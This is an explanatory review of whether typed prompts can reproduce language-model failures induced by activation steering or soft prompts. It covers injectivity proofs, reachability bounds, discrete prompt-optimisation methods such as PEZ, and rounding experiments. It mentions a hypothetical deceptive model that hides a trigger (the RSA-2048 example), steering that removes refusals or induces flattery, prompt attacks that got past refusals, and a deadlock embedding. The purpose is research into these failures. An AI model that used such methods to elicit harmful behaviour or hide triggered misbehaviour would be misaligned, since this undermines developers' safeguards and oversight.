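# Finding text inputs that reproduce harmful internal states of language models

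## Internal states, text inputs and three ways they can match

A large language model takes in text and produces text, one word or piece of a word at a time. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, and anyone with the model's files can read and overwrite these numbers while the model runs. Researchers have used such edits to make models stop refusing requests, flatter users or take on a malicious persona. Most users don't have this access and can only send the model text, through a chat window or a programming interface.

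A researcher who produces a failure by editing a model's internal state still doesn't know whether any text would produce it too. If some text would, ordinary users can trigger the failure by accident or search for it deliberately. If not, it matters mainly where people can run the model on their own machines and alter its workings. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) criticises the research literature for often treating these cases as the same, assuming that prompts can bring out a behaviour because internal edits do so easily. Telling the cases apart requires some care, because text could "produce" the failure in at least three senses.

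### From a typed sentence to activations

Suppose a user types "What is the capital of France?" The model's software first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. This sentence might become seven tokens, counting the question mark. Since the vocabulary is fixed and the model accepts only so many tokens at once, the number of possible inputs is finite but very large. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different inputs of ten tokens.

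A lookup table then replaces each token with its embedding, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. From this point on the model works with continuous quantities. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and at each layer the model holds one vector for each token position. That vector is the activation, or internal state, at that layer and position. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the work of a layer as two additions:

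h̃ᵢ = hᵢ + attention(h₁, …, hᵢ)

hᵢ (next layer) = h̃ᵢ + MLP(h̃ᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the activation at position i. Attention brings in information from that position and the ones before it, while the MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small neural network) transforms each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, so what one layer adds carries forward to all later layers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats.

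In a model with 28 layers, the seven-token question produces 196 activations. The user influences all of them, but only by choosing the tokens.

### Where soft prompts and steering vectors intervene

A researcher with full access to a model can skip the lookup table and supply the input vectors directly. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, distinguishes a discrete token, which corresponds to an entry in the vocabulary, from a soft token, which is any vector in the embedding space. A soft prompt is a sequence of soft tokens. The model processes it exactly as it would process embedded text, but it may contain vectors that don't match any real token and that typed text therefore can't produce.

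A steering vector acts further in. The researcher picks a layer and one or more token positions, and replaces the activation h with

h' = h + αv

where v is a fixed vector and the number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour that v stands for and a negative α pushes it away. Practice varies as to where and for how long. Mishra and colleagues define steering as an addition at every position, including the tokens that the model itself generates. Zhu and Zhu found that an intervention over a short span, sometimes a single token, often keeps much of the effect.

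To find v, researchers usually take a difference of means. They collect one set of texts that show the behaviour and a contrasting set that do not, run both through the model, record the activations at a chosen layer and position, and subtract one average from the other:

v = (mean activation on texts with the behaviour) − (mean activation on texts without it)

Akar built an "answer in German" vector this way. One set contained German questions and responses from an instruction dataset, and the other contained their English counterparts. Akar used the activation at the second-to-last token of each response. The method assumes that a concept such as "German" corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that moving along the direction strengthens the concept. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis.

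Prompts also change activations. For example, adding "Answer in German" to a question changes the activations at the tokens that follow. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes prompting as a type of steering that applies a different intervention at each token, and uses this view to design steering methods that imitate prompts. Zhu and Zhu prove a local version of the connection for a single attention head, the component that gives each available token a weight and outputs a weighted average of the tokens' "values". An extra prompt token adds one weight and one value. Steering can produce the same output without the extra token by shifting an existing token's activation until its weight equals the sum of the two weights and its value equals the weighted average of the two values. This works provided some direction in activation space changes the token's weight but not its value.

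The theorem covers one head at one layer with the surrounding activations held fixed, and Zhu and Zhu leave aside equivalence across a whole model. It also concerns finding a vector that imitates a given prompt token. This is easier than the reverse, because a researcher can choose the vector from a continuum, while a user trying to imitate a vector can choose only from the vocabulary.

### Why anyone searches inside the model first

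Part of the reason is practical. With continuous vectors, a researcher can compute a gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each number to bring the model closer to a target behaviour, then adjust the numbers slightly and repeat. Text cannot be changed in such small steps, since there is nothing halfway between "capital" and "city". Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that gradient methods therefore cannot generate text attacks directly, and that many earlier researchers instead attacked the embeddings, which can be regarded as the model's first internal state.

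The other part is an older ambition from AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what their developers intend. Evan Hubinger set it out in a 2019 post, *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, building on proposals by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. In ordinary adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make a model behave unacceptably, and training penalises the model for that behaviour. But the adversary may be unable to construct the relevant input during training. Christiano's example is a deceptive model that misbehaves only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number from a public factoring challenge. No factorisation was known when the post appeared, so even an adversary that understood the model perfectly could not have written the triggering input. If someone later published the factors, the deployed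 model would misbehave when it saw them.

Christiano's remedy was to let the adversary describe a situation in which the model would behave unacceptably, instead of producing an actual input. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input and reports two conditions that Christiano set for it. It must remain easy enough for the model to avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input, and it must be easy for the adversary to find a bad pseudo-input whenever one exists.

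These conditions are in tension. If the adversary may describe anything, it can propose "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", and no model can pass that test. Christiano wanted to rule such descriptions out. Hubinger preferred to weight each description by how likely it is to come true. The penalty is the probability that an input fitting the description appears in deployment, multiplied by the probability that the model then behaves unacceptably. A description that no input will ever fit therefore adds no penalty. The difficulty is then estimating the first probability, which is especially hard in a case Hubinger raises, where the model's misbehaviour depends on a condition and nobody knows whether any input satisfies it.

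A later forum post, *Latent Adversarial Training*, turned the description into a direct edit of the model's activations, made by an adversary nicknamed the Surgeon. For the model that waits for a solution to a cryptographic problem, the Surgeon only has to find the activations somewhere in the middle of the network that the solution would have changed, and make the same change without having the solution.

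The post also notes that an unrestricted Surgeon would prove nothing, because it could force any model to print a forbidden word by pushing the last layer towards that word. The post therefore proposes barring the Surgeon from the final layers, letting it change perhaps a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change. One commenter pointed out that if the switch is an activation that must become very large, a Surgeon limited to small changes would have to find the right combination of upstream changes, which might be as hard as factoring the number. Another commenter doubted that selectively editing the internal state is any easier than searching over inputs.

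Casper and colleagues later hypothesized that failures that are hard to bring out through the input may be comparatively easy to bring out in the latent space. They note in a footnote that real inputs cannot induce every latent state. This is an advantage for their purpose, because they train models against internal attacks to cover failures that developers have not foreseen, and including some states that no input can induce does no obvious harm. But for someone who wants to know what a user could do by typing text, those states are false alarms that have to be separated from the states real inputs can induce.

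### Three standards, worked through on a toy model

Whether a text matches an internal change depends on the standard used. An exact match is a text that produces activation vectors identical to those produced by the change. A near match is a text whose activations fall within a stated distance of the target, at stated layers and positions. A same-behaviour match is a text that makes the model act as it did under the internal change, regardless of the activations.

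A toy model shows how much these can differ. Its internal state is a pair of numbers, and it accepts only six prompts. It answers in German when the first number is above 5 and in English otherwise. The second number does not affect the language.

The steering vector v is the mean state of the two German questions in the table below, C and D, minus the mean state of the two plain English ones, A and B, so v = (10, 10) − (2, 4) = (8, 6). Steering prompt A at half strength (α = 0.5) moves its state from (2, 2) to (6, 5), and the model answers an English question in German. This answer is the "failure", and (6, 5) is the target. The last column gives the straight-line distance from each prompt's ordinary state to the target.

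| Prompt | State | Answers in | Distance to (6, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. What is the capital of France? | (2, 2) | English | 5.0 |
| B. Name the capital of France. | (2, 6) | English | 4.1 |
| C. Nenne die Hauptstadt von Frankreich. | (10, 6) | German | 4.1 |
| D. Was ist die Hauptstadt von Frankreich? | (10, 14) | German | 9.8 |
| E. What is the capital of France, bitte? | (5, 5) | English | 1.0 |
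| F. What is the capital of France? Answer in German. | (9, 1) | German | 5.0 |

No prompt produces the state (6, 5), so the failure has no exact match. Prompt E is a near match at a tolerance of 1, because its stray German "please" moves the state most of the way there. But E's state stops just short of the boundary, so the model still answers in English. Prompt F gets the German answer, but its state is as far from (6, 5) as the unsteered question's was. Whether the failure has a text counterpart therefore depends on the kind of match required: no prompt qualifies if the state must be identical, E qualifies if the state must be close, and F, an unrelated prompt, qualifies if only the behavior must match.

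Whether a prompt counts as a near match also depends on the researcher's choices. With a tolerance of 0.5, E no longer qualifies. With a tolerance of 4.5, B also qualifies, although it is an ordinary English question with an English answer. Changing the steering strength to α = 1 moves the target to (10, 8). The closest prompt is then C, at a distance of 2, and the model does answer it in German. A report that text "comes close" to a steered state is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the tolerance, the steering strength and a distance for comparison, such as how far the steering moved the state.

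Unlike the toy model, real models have a state at every layer and position. If a text reproduces the activations at one layer across all positions, including those of the tokens the model goes on to generate, then everything computed from that layer onwards is the same, and so is the behaviour. A match at only one position doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, because attention at later positions also draws on the others. Two texts can also differ in length, making it unclear which positions to compare. Akar avoids this problem by reading activations at the fixed marker tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the reply, which are present whatever the user typed.

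As with prompt F, text can reproduce a real model's steered behaviour without bringing its activations near the steered state. Mishra and colleagues gave a small Llama model prompts that began with up to 64 worked examples of the behaviour that steering had produced. With enough examples, the model often behaved similarly, but its activations moved further from the steered ones as examples were added and were closest with none. The length of the added text may explain some of that distance. Even so, screening prompts by their distance from the steered state would have rejected the ones that worked. The researchers prove that steered states almost never have an exact match, but leave open how close ordinary text can come.

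## What mathematical proofs say about the states text can reach

Mishra and colleagues proved that steered states almost never have an exact match in text. Their proof extends an earlier theorem about unsteered prompts. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost never produce the same internal state. Both results concern exact matches. Separate theoretical work on which outputs prompts can produce, regardless of the internal states involved, shows that text is much more capable of producing chosen outputs than of matching states exactly.

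### Why two prompts almost never share a state

The theorem concerns the activation at a prompt's last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. The activation that prompt s produces there is written r(s; θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. If s and s′ are different prompts, then r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ), except for a set of values of θ that has probability zero. Mathematicians call a mapping injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The result isn't obvious, because parts of the model discard information. For example, normalisation layers rescale vectors to a standard size, which removes most of the difference between a vector and twice that vector.

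The proof holds the two prompts fixed and lets the parameters vary. It works with the squared distance between the two states,

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals its Taylor series, a polynomial with infinitely many terms. Additions, multiplications, exponentials and divisions by numbers that stay above zero all have this property, and combining them preserves it. Nikolaou and colleagues check that the components of a standard language model are all of this kind.

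A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, where measure generalises length, area and volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, and the curve has no area. If a real-analytic function were zero across a whole region, every coefficient of its Taylor series there would be zero, which would force the function to be zero everywhere. This argument doesn't hold for functions that are merely smooth, which can be zero across a region and then rise outside it.

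To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one parameter setting that separates the two prompts, meaning that it gives them different last states. If the prompts end in different tokens, such as a question mark and a full stop, we can switch off every layer. The last state is then the last token's embedding plus a vector for its position, so giving the two tokens different embeddings separates the prompts. If the prompts end in the same token but differ earlier, as "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Spain?" do, one attention head can put almost all its weight on the first position where they differ and copy the content of that position into the last state. A model with these parameters would be useless for language, but this doesn't matter because the proof only requires that such parameters exist.

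Developers start training from random parameters drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve. Such a draw has zero probability of landing in a set of measure zero. This holds for all pairs of prompts at once, because there are finitely many pairs and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero.

The probability of a collision stays at zero after any finite number of gradient descent steps, including steps computed on small batches of data. Each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η the step size. To create collisions with positive probability, this update would have to map a region of positive volume into a set of zero volume. That can happen only at points where the determinant of the update's Jacobian matrix, which measures how the update scales volume locally, is zero. The determinant is a real-analytic function of θ and isn't zero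 everywhere, so those points also have measure zero. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the argument to the last-token state at every layer and to Adam, a widely used optimiser.

The proof requires a finite vocabulary and prompt length, real-analytic activation functions (which excludes ReLU, because it has a corner at zero), random starting parameters, and step sizes between 0 and 1. Von Strauss adds that clipping gradients, forcing parameters back into a permitted range, and training in low precision can break the guarantee. Someone could also build a collision deliberately, for example by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

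The most important assumption is that the model computes with exact real numbers. Computers store each parameter with a limited number of digits, so the possible parameter settings form a finite set, which has measure zero. A theorem that allows exceptions of measure zero therefore gives no strict guarantee for any model that runs on a computer. Only tests can show how closely real models match the idealised model in the theorem.

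Tests so far closely match the mathematical prediction that different prompts produce different internal states. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in each of several models and found no collisions, defined as two states less than 0.000001 apart. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. They also found no collisions after quantising the models' weights, which means storing them more coarsely to save memory. Von Strauss quantised the activations and found no collisions at 8 bits but a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Quantising activations can merge neighbouring states directly, whereas quantising weights produces a slightly different model that still computes finely graded states.

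### Three theorems about steered states

Mishra and colleagues replace one of the two prompts with a steered one. Because they steer at every position, the state at position i is

r̃ᵢ = F(r̃₁, …, r̃ᵢ₋₁, s̃ᵢ; θ) + αv

where F is the model's ordinary computation from the earlier states and the current token s̃ᵢ. A collision now means that r̃ᵢ equals the state that some other prompt produces without steering. The researchers prove that this has probability zero for two kinds of steering vector, and then consider a vector built to make it happen.

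If v is random, the earlier proof carries over almost unchanged. The squared distance between the steered and unsteered states is jointly real-analytic in θ and v. Setting v to zero recovers h, which isn't zero everywhere, so the collisions again have measure zero. Intuitively, there are finitely many available prompts, so their states are isolated points in a continuous space. At the first steered position, exactly one vector leads from the starting state to each of these points, and a random draw will miss them all.

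In practice, v is usually a difference of means rather than a random vector. Because it is made from prompt states, adding it to one prompt's state might be more likely to give another prompt's state. This can certainly happen when each of the two contrasting sets contains a single text. In the toy model of the previous section, prompt A has the state (2, 2) and prompt C has (10, 6). If A and C are the only two texts, then v = (8, 4), and adding v to A's state gives C's state exactly. The theorem therefore requires at least two texts in each set. A difference-of-means vector is a real-analytic function of θ, so the proof again needs only one parameter setting without a collision.

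To construct that setting, the researchers assume that some pair of texts in the contrast sets differs in length and that, within each set, no position holds the same token in every text. They consider both assumptions true of all practical contrast sets. The second is doubtful as stated, because chat software opens every conversation with the same marker tokens. The gap looks repairable, since tokens shared by the two sets tend to cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other, but the published proof doesn't cover this case.

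A researcher can also force a match at one position by setting v to the difference between the two states there, but the third theorem shows that the match breaks at the next token with probability one. Suppose two texts' states differ by (8, 4) at one token and by (3, −1) at the next. Adding (8, 4) at both closes the gap at the first of these tokens but leaves a gap of (−5, −5) at the second. Reproducing a whole steered reply would require the same difference at every token, and the proof shows that each such coincidence has probability zero.

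All three theorems assume exact arithmetic. In a model with quantised activations, a steered state and a prompt's state may round to the same values. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover quantisation, although their tests on one 4-bit model gave results similar to those on the full-precision version.

### How close text might still come

A set of measure zero can still have members arbitrarily close to every point in a space. The rational numbers, fractions such as 1/2 and 22/7, have measure zero on the number line, so a real number drawn at random is rational with probability zero. Yet every real number has rationals arbitrarily close to it. For example, 22/7 is within 0.0013 of π, and 355/113 is within 0.0000003.

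Unlike the rationals, prompt states are finite in number, so any steered state without an exact match lies at some positive distance from the nearest prompt state. The theorems don't determine whether that distance is a billionth or ten. Its size matters because the later layers compute continuous functions. If text brings the states at all positions close enough to the steered ones, the model's next-token probabilities will be nearly the same.

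Very strong steering provably moves a state far from every state that a prompt can produce. Normalisation limits the size of each layer's input, so each layer can add only a limited amount to the residual stream. In a given model, the states that prompts of any length produce at a given layer therefore all have a norm below some bound B. Steering with strength α along a vector v moves a state by α‖v‖, so the result is at least α‖v‖ − 2B away from every prompt state. For large enough α, this rules out near matches as well as exact ones. But researchers rarely steer that hard, because the output degenerates. Mishra and colleagues had to halve the strength recommended for one of their vectors in two of their three models to avoid nonsense.

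Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, prove a more detailed bound for a single self-attention layer. They keep some text fixed and let a user add k tokens in front of it. Each added token can shift the layer's output at the fixed positions by only a limited amount. A target output is out of reach if, at any fixed position,

‖Y⊥‖ > kγ

The added tokens would have to cancel Y⊥, the part of the fixed text's output that is perpendicular to the target. The number γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of the added vectors. The proof allows any vectors up to that size, so any target it rules out is also unreachable with real tokens. It covers only exact matches to the output of one attention layer, not the whole network. The limit rises with k, so the proof rules out fewer targets as prompts get longer.

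Counting gives a rough idea of how thinly prompts could cover the space of states. If a model's states contain 2,048 numbers, dividing the range of each number into ten bins cuts the space into 10²⁰⁴⁸ cells. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens, so even if every one landed in a different cell, they would occupy only one cell in 10¹⁹⁴⁶. Each further token multiplies the number of prompts by 128,000, and at about 400 tokens there are as many prompts as cells. For a target that covers ten positions instead of one, the number of cells rises to 10²⁰⁴⁸⁰, and prompts need about 4,000 tokens to match it in number.

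For short prompts, the count proves that nearly all cells are empty. It doesn't prove that a particular steered state lies in an empty cell, because steering starts from a prompt's state and moves it in a direction computed from other prompts' states. For long prompts, the count shows that there are enough prompts to fill every cell, but their states may all lie in a small part of the space. The cells are also coarse, since two states in the same cell can differ by almost a full bin width in each of 2,048 dimensions, a straight-line distance of about 45 bin widths.

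Some evidence suggests that the states text can reach are crowded together. Von Strauss found several collisions, which would be all but impossible in any sample a researcher could collect if states were spread evenly over the 16²⁰⁴⁸ values that 4-bit activations allow in such a model. He also found that the distance per differing token between the states of the hardest-to-distinguish pairs shrinks as prompts get longer. Longer prompts may therefore add many new states without reaching much more of the space. Neither finding shows whether steered states lie in the crowded part of the space, and only measurements of steered states can settle that.

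Mishra and colleagues sometimes claim more than their theorems support. They conclude in one figure caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt." This is correct if "behavior" means the exact activations, but not if it means what the model writes, which is how most readers will take it. The prompts with many worked examples are one counterexample in the paper. Another is a simple text-only attack that got past refusals nearly as often as steering did in five of the six models that had no special training against internal attacks. The paper's narrower conclusion, that success with steering does not prove a prompt would succeed, is sound.

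### Which behaviours a prompt can produce

A behaviour is an easier target than a state because many states lead to the same output. When a model always picks its most probable token, every state in a region of the final layer yields the same token. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a one-token prompt and got only 24,426 different completions. Thousands of these prompts therefore shared a completion with another prompt, even though all 32,000 should produce different states according to the injectivity theorem.

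A useful standard for "same behaviour" has to be looser than identical output probabilities. It could require the same most likely reply, for example, or the same score on a test of the behaviour. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), Hu, Koyejo and Potts extend the injectivity theorem from states to output probabilities and show that two different prompts almost surely never give exactly the same probabilities for every possible response.

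The most general argument that text can bring out a behaviour comes from Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model's output distribution as a mixture of two components,

P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

where P₋ shows the unwanted behaviour, P₊ doesn't, and w may be tiny. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is speaking. By Bayes' rule, reading a text s multiplies the odds of P₋ by P₋(s)/P₊(s). If each sentence typical of P₋ is on average e^β times as likely under P₋ as under P₊, then n such sentences multiply the odds by about e^(βn), and a long enough prompt overcomes any positive w. The theorem guarantees a prompt of

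(1/β)(log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the model's average behaviour score to within ε of a level characteristic of P₋, on a scale from −1 to 1.

As a harmless example, let P₋ be a component that writes German, with a weight w of one in a billion. With β = 5 and ε = 0.1, both within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models, the formula gives a prompt of about five German sentences. The required length grows only with the logarithm of 1/w, so making a behaviour a thousand times rarer adds less than a sentence and a half to this prompt. Fixed instructions placed before the user's text lengthen it more, because the guaranteed length grows in proportion to the length of the instructions.

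This result concerns the same-behaviour standard and depends heavily on its assumptions. The unwanted component must remain distinguishable from the other one no matter how much text came before, and it must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt. Nobody has extracted such components from a real model. Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to stand in for P₋. The original model's behaviour shifted after about three sentences, roughly as many as the theory predicted. This supports the mechanism but doesn't show that the mixture exists.

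If latent-space steering strengthens something the model already does on rare occasions, the theorem suggests that text can strengthen it too. If steering creates a behaviour that corresponds to no component of the original mixture, the theorem doesn't apply. The theorem needs a component that produces the behaviour consistently, so it isn't enough for the model to give every possible sentence some small probability. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion by treating the model as a Bayesian predictor that a prompt conditions. On this account, some target tasks have no optimal prompt, and for those only changing the weights will help.

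Bhargava and colleagues tested how well short prompts can control a model's next token in practice. For each of a set of Wikipedia excerpts, they picked a target token and searched for up to ten tokens that, placed before the excerpt, would make the target the most likely next token. Across two Falcon models and Llama-7B, they succeeded for at least 97% of targets when the target was the token that actually came next, and for at least 85% when it was among the model's 75 most likely tokens. For targets drawn from the entire vocabulary, the rate in Falcon-7B was 46%. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four added tokens or fewer, so a prompt can sometimes produce an output that initially had a low probability. These rates are lower bounds, since the search may have missed prompts that work. They also concern only one token of output, which is far less than a persona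 or a lasting change of attitude.

In *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues prove that when prompts are sufficiently shorter than answers, every model has some answers that no such prompt can reach, because there are far more answers than prompts. With the vocabulary used above, there are about 10¹⁰² prompts of 20 tokens but 10²⁰⁴ possible answers of 40 tokens. Each prompt can give at most two answers a probability of one half or more, so nearly all 40-token answers have no 20-token prompt that produces them reliably. This limit applies to exact wording. A prompt meant to get a reply in German can succeed by producing any of an enormous number of answers.

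Steering vectors usually work across many questions, so a full text counterpart would have to be a single prompt that does the same. Yu and colleagues identify several obstacles to this. For some sets of questions, every model has some set of answers that no single prompt of reasonable length can produce. The average influence of a short prompt fades over a very long answer, whereas steering, as Mishra and colleagues define it, is applied again at every token. A prompt much longer than the question can outweigh it, so that the model gives the same answer to different questions. Deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in polynomial time. These limits concern what holds for all tasks or in the worst case, and may well not apply to a particular steered behaviour.

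Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that there is a single transformer, the type of network behind current language models, that can compute any computable function when given the right prompt. But that transformer was chosen for the proof, while a user has to work with whatever model a company has trained.

Much of prompting's seemingly unlimited power also comes from continuous inputs. A model that always picks its most probable token can produce at most V different outputs from one-token prompts, where V is the size of the vocabulary. Petrov and colleagues construct a transformer in which one freely chosen input vector, or soft token, can produce all Vᴺ possible outputs of N tokens. The vector has N coordinates, each encoding one token of the desired output, and the network decodes them. In LLaMA-7B, the 32,000 real tokens produced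 24,426 different completions, while a partial search over soft tokens found 46,812 different ten-token outputs.

The results are stronger when the method has more freedom. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024) shows that prefix-tuning, which adds freely chosen vectors at the input and at every layer, can make certain pretrained transformers approximate any function from a broad class. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) shows that a soft prompt can do something similar even in a one-layer attention network with random, untrained weights.

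Continuous inputs have limits too when the model is fixed. Petrov and colleagues show that a prefix can't change how an attention head divides its attention among the other tokens, as long as those tokens' activations stay the same. With a one-vector prefix, the head's output at a given position becomes

a·u + (1 − a)·t

where t is the output without the prefix, u is a fixed vector that the prefix supplies, and a is the share of attention that the prefix takes. In their experiments, a small transformer that had learned to sort numbers in ascending order couldn't be switched to descending order by a prefix, although retraining its weights achieved this. Real tokens face the same restriction and have far fewer vectors to choose from, so the success of a soft prompt doesn't establish that any sequence of words would produce the same output.

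## Experiments that round optimised embeddings to the nearest words

The most direct way to turn a soft prompt into text is to replace each of its vectors with the closest token in the vocabulary. For an optimised vector v, nearest-token projection picks the token

t* = argmin ‖v − g(t)‖, taken over all tokens t in the vocabulary,

where g(t) is the embedding of token t. The procedure handles each vector separately, costs very little to compute and always gives a sequence of real tokens. But when researchers have applied it to soft prompts that work, the resulting text has usually lost the effect.

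A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a toy model reads an English question followed by one extra input vector (x, y). It gives this vector a score of 3y − x and answers in German if the score is above 4. An optimiser starts from the embedding of "please", which is (3, 2) and scores only 3. The gradient of the score is (−1, 3), so a step of size 0.2 leads to

(3, 2) + 0.2 × (−1, 3) = (2.8, 2.6)

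This vector scores 5, and the model answers in German. The vocabulary contains four tokens:

| Token | Embedding | Score | Answers in | Distance to (2.8, 2.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | (3, 2) | 3 | English | 0.6 |
| today | (1, 1) | 2 | English | 2.4 |
| thanks | (6, 3) | 3 | English | 3.2 |
| German | (2, 6) | 16 | German | 3.5 |

Rounding returns the vector to "please", which undoes the step that produced the German answer. One token in the vocabulary does work, but it is the farthest of the four.

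Changing the measure of closeness doesn't help in this example. Cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, picks "today", and the dot product, which also favours long embeddings, picks "thanks". Three common measures therefore give three different tokens, none of which produces German.

### Rounding during the search

One fix is to round after every gradient step, so that the search stays on real tokens. This fails in the toy model because each step of 0.2 ends closest to "please", and rounding returns the embedding to that word. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in real models, where the search stalls if the neighbouring tokens are far away and the step size is poorly tuned.

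The PEZ method keeps a continuous copy of the prompt alongside the rounded one. At each step it rounds the continuous copy to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the continuous copy. It rounds once more at the end. The idea comes from work on neural networks with binary weights, where researchers found that keeping a continuous copy of the weights gave better results than rounding them between steps.

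In the toy model, the continuous copy moves from (3, 2) through (2.8, 2.6), (2.6, 3.2) and (2.4, 3.8), all of which round to "please". The fourth step takes it to (2.2, 4.4), where the closest token is "German". An ordinary soft-prompt search would have stopped after the first step because the soft vector already worked. PEZ continues because it evaluates the rounded token, and "please" still fails.

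Wen and colleagues tested PEZ on text classification with GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019. When labelling film reviews as positive or negative, the model was right 80.8% of the time with a fixed template alone, 88.1% with a PEZ prompt and 93.4% with a soft prompt. When it sorted news articles by topic, and the search used only two examples per topic, the figures were 58.3%, 70.9% and 74.9% respectively. The PEZ prompts, which consist of real tokens, achieved a little over half of the soft prompt's gain over the template on film reviews and about three-quarters on news articles.

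It is less clear how much of this is due to the continuous copy. On the film reviews, two older methods that round after every step did about as well as PEZ, at 87.6% and 88.3%. PEZ had a clearer advantage when Wen and colleagues moved the best prompts to a larger model, OPT-6.7B. PEZ's prompts raised that model's accuracy from 58.7% to 72.4%, while those from the older methods reached 65.3% and 61.7%. The soft prompt couldn't be moved, because the two models' embeddings have different dimensions.

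PEZ searches for the same behaviour, accepting any tokens that do well on the task, rather than translating a given soft prompt into words. The behaviour here was also easy to produce, since GPT-2 already got about four in five film reviews right without help. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that PEZ would find text for a behaviour that a model almost never shows.

Another repair replaces the choice of a token with a weighted mixture of all tokens. The optimiser gives each token t an adjustable score aₜ, and the model receives the averaged embedding

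e = Σ pₜ g(t), where pₜ = exp((aₜ + nₜ)/τ) / Σₛ exp((aₛ + nₛ)/τ)

nₜ is random noise drawn from a Gumbel distribution. With this noise, picking the token with the highest noisy score is equivalent to sampling from the probabilities that the scores define. The embedding e changes smoothly with the scores, so gradient descent can adjust the scores. Gradually lowering the temperature τ sharpens the mixture until nearly all the weight is on one token. This method is called the Gumbel-softmax relaxation.

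The toy model shows why the gradual sharpening matters. Ignoring noise, a mixture of 85% "please" and 15% "German" gives the vector (2.85, 2.6), which scores 4.95 and produces a German answer, even though "please" alone does not. Halving the temperature squares the ratio between the two weights. The weight of "German" then falls to only 3%, the score drops to 3.4, and the model answers in English again. To get a German answer back, the optimiser has to raise the score of "German" itself. If the temperature falls too quickly, the search ends on "please" before the optimiser can do this.

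In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) are sceptical of searching over word probabilities because a mixture of tokens is itself a soft prompt, so the search can find mixtures that work for reasons unrelated to the words in them. Sharpening the probabilities ensures that the search ends on a real token, but that token may not work.

### What rounding did to optimised prompts

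*One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough tests of plain rounding. The tests used reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers optimised a single input vector that made an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama keep reconsidering instead of concluding. They placed it before 50 school-level maths questions and limited each answer to 4,000 tokens. The model hit the limit on all 50 questions. Without the vector, it did so on 2% of them and used 921 tokens on average.

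Replacing the vector with its nearest token removed the effect, as measured by the optimisation loss, which typically returned to its level before training. The researchers didn't report how often the model hit the token limit with the rounded token, so it may still have lengthened some answers.

To find out why, they first trained two working vectors, e₁ and e₂, from different random starts and tested points on the straight line between them:

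e(α) = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂

The loss stayed low near both ends of the line, so each vector could move somewhat without losing its effect. When the researchers rounded each point on the line to its nearest token, the loss was high everywhere, including at the ends. They concluded that rounding moves the vector too far to preserve its effect.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a vector that tolerated changes better would survive rounding. They added random noise to the vector at every training step, so that only a vector that worked despite the noise could achieve a low loss. Training succeeded even with noise about ten times as large as the typical spread of values in the model's own embeddings, but rounding still destroyed the effect.

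This result suggests that the direction of the rounding error matters as well as its size. The model's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, so typically only about 1/64 of a random displacement's length (one over the square root of 4,096) lies along the direction that produces the effect. Rounding, by contrast, removes whatever part of the vector no nearby token shares, which may be precisely what the optimiser added. In the toy model, the rounding error points exactly opposite to the useful step. A vector can therefore withstand a lot of random noise and still fail when rounded.

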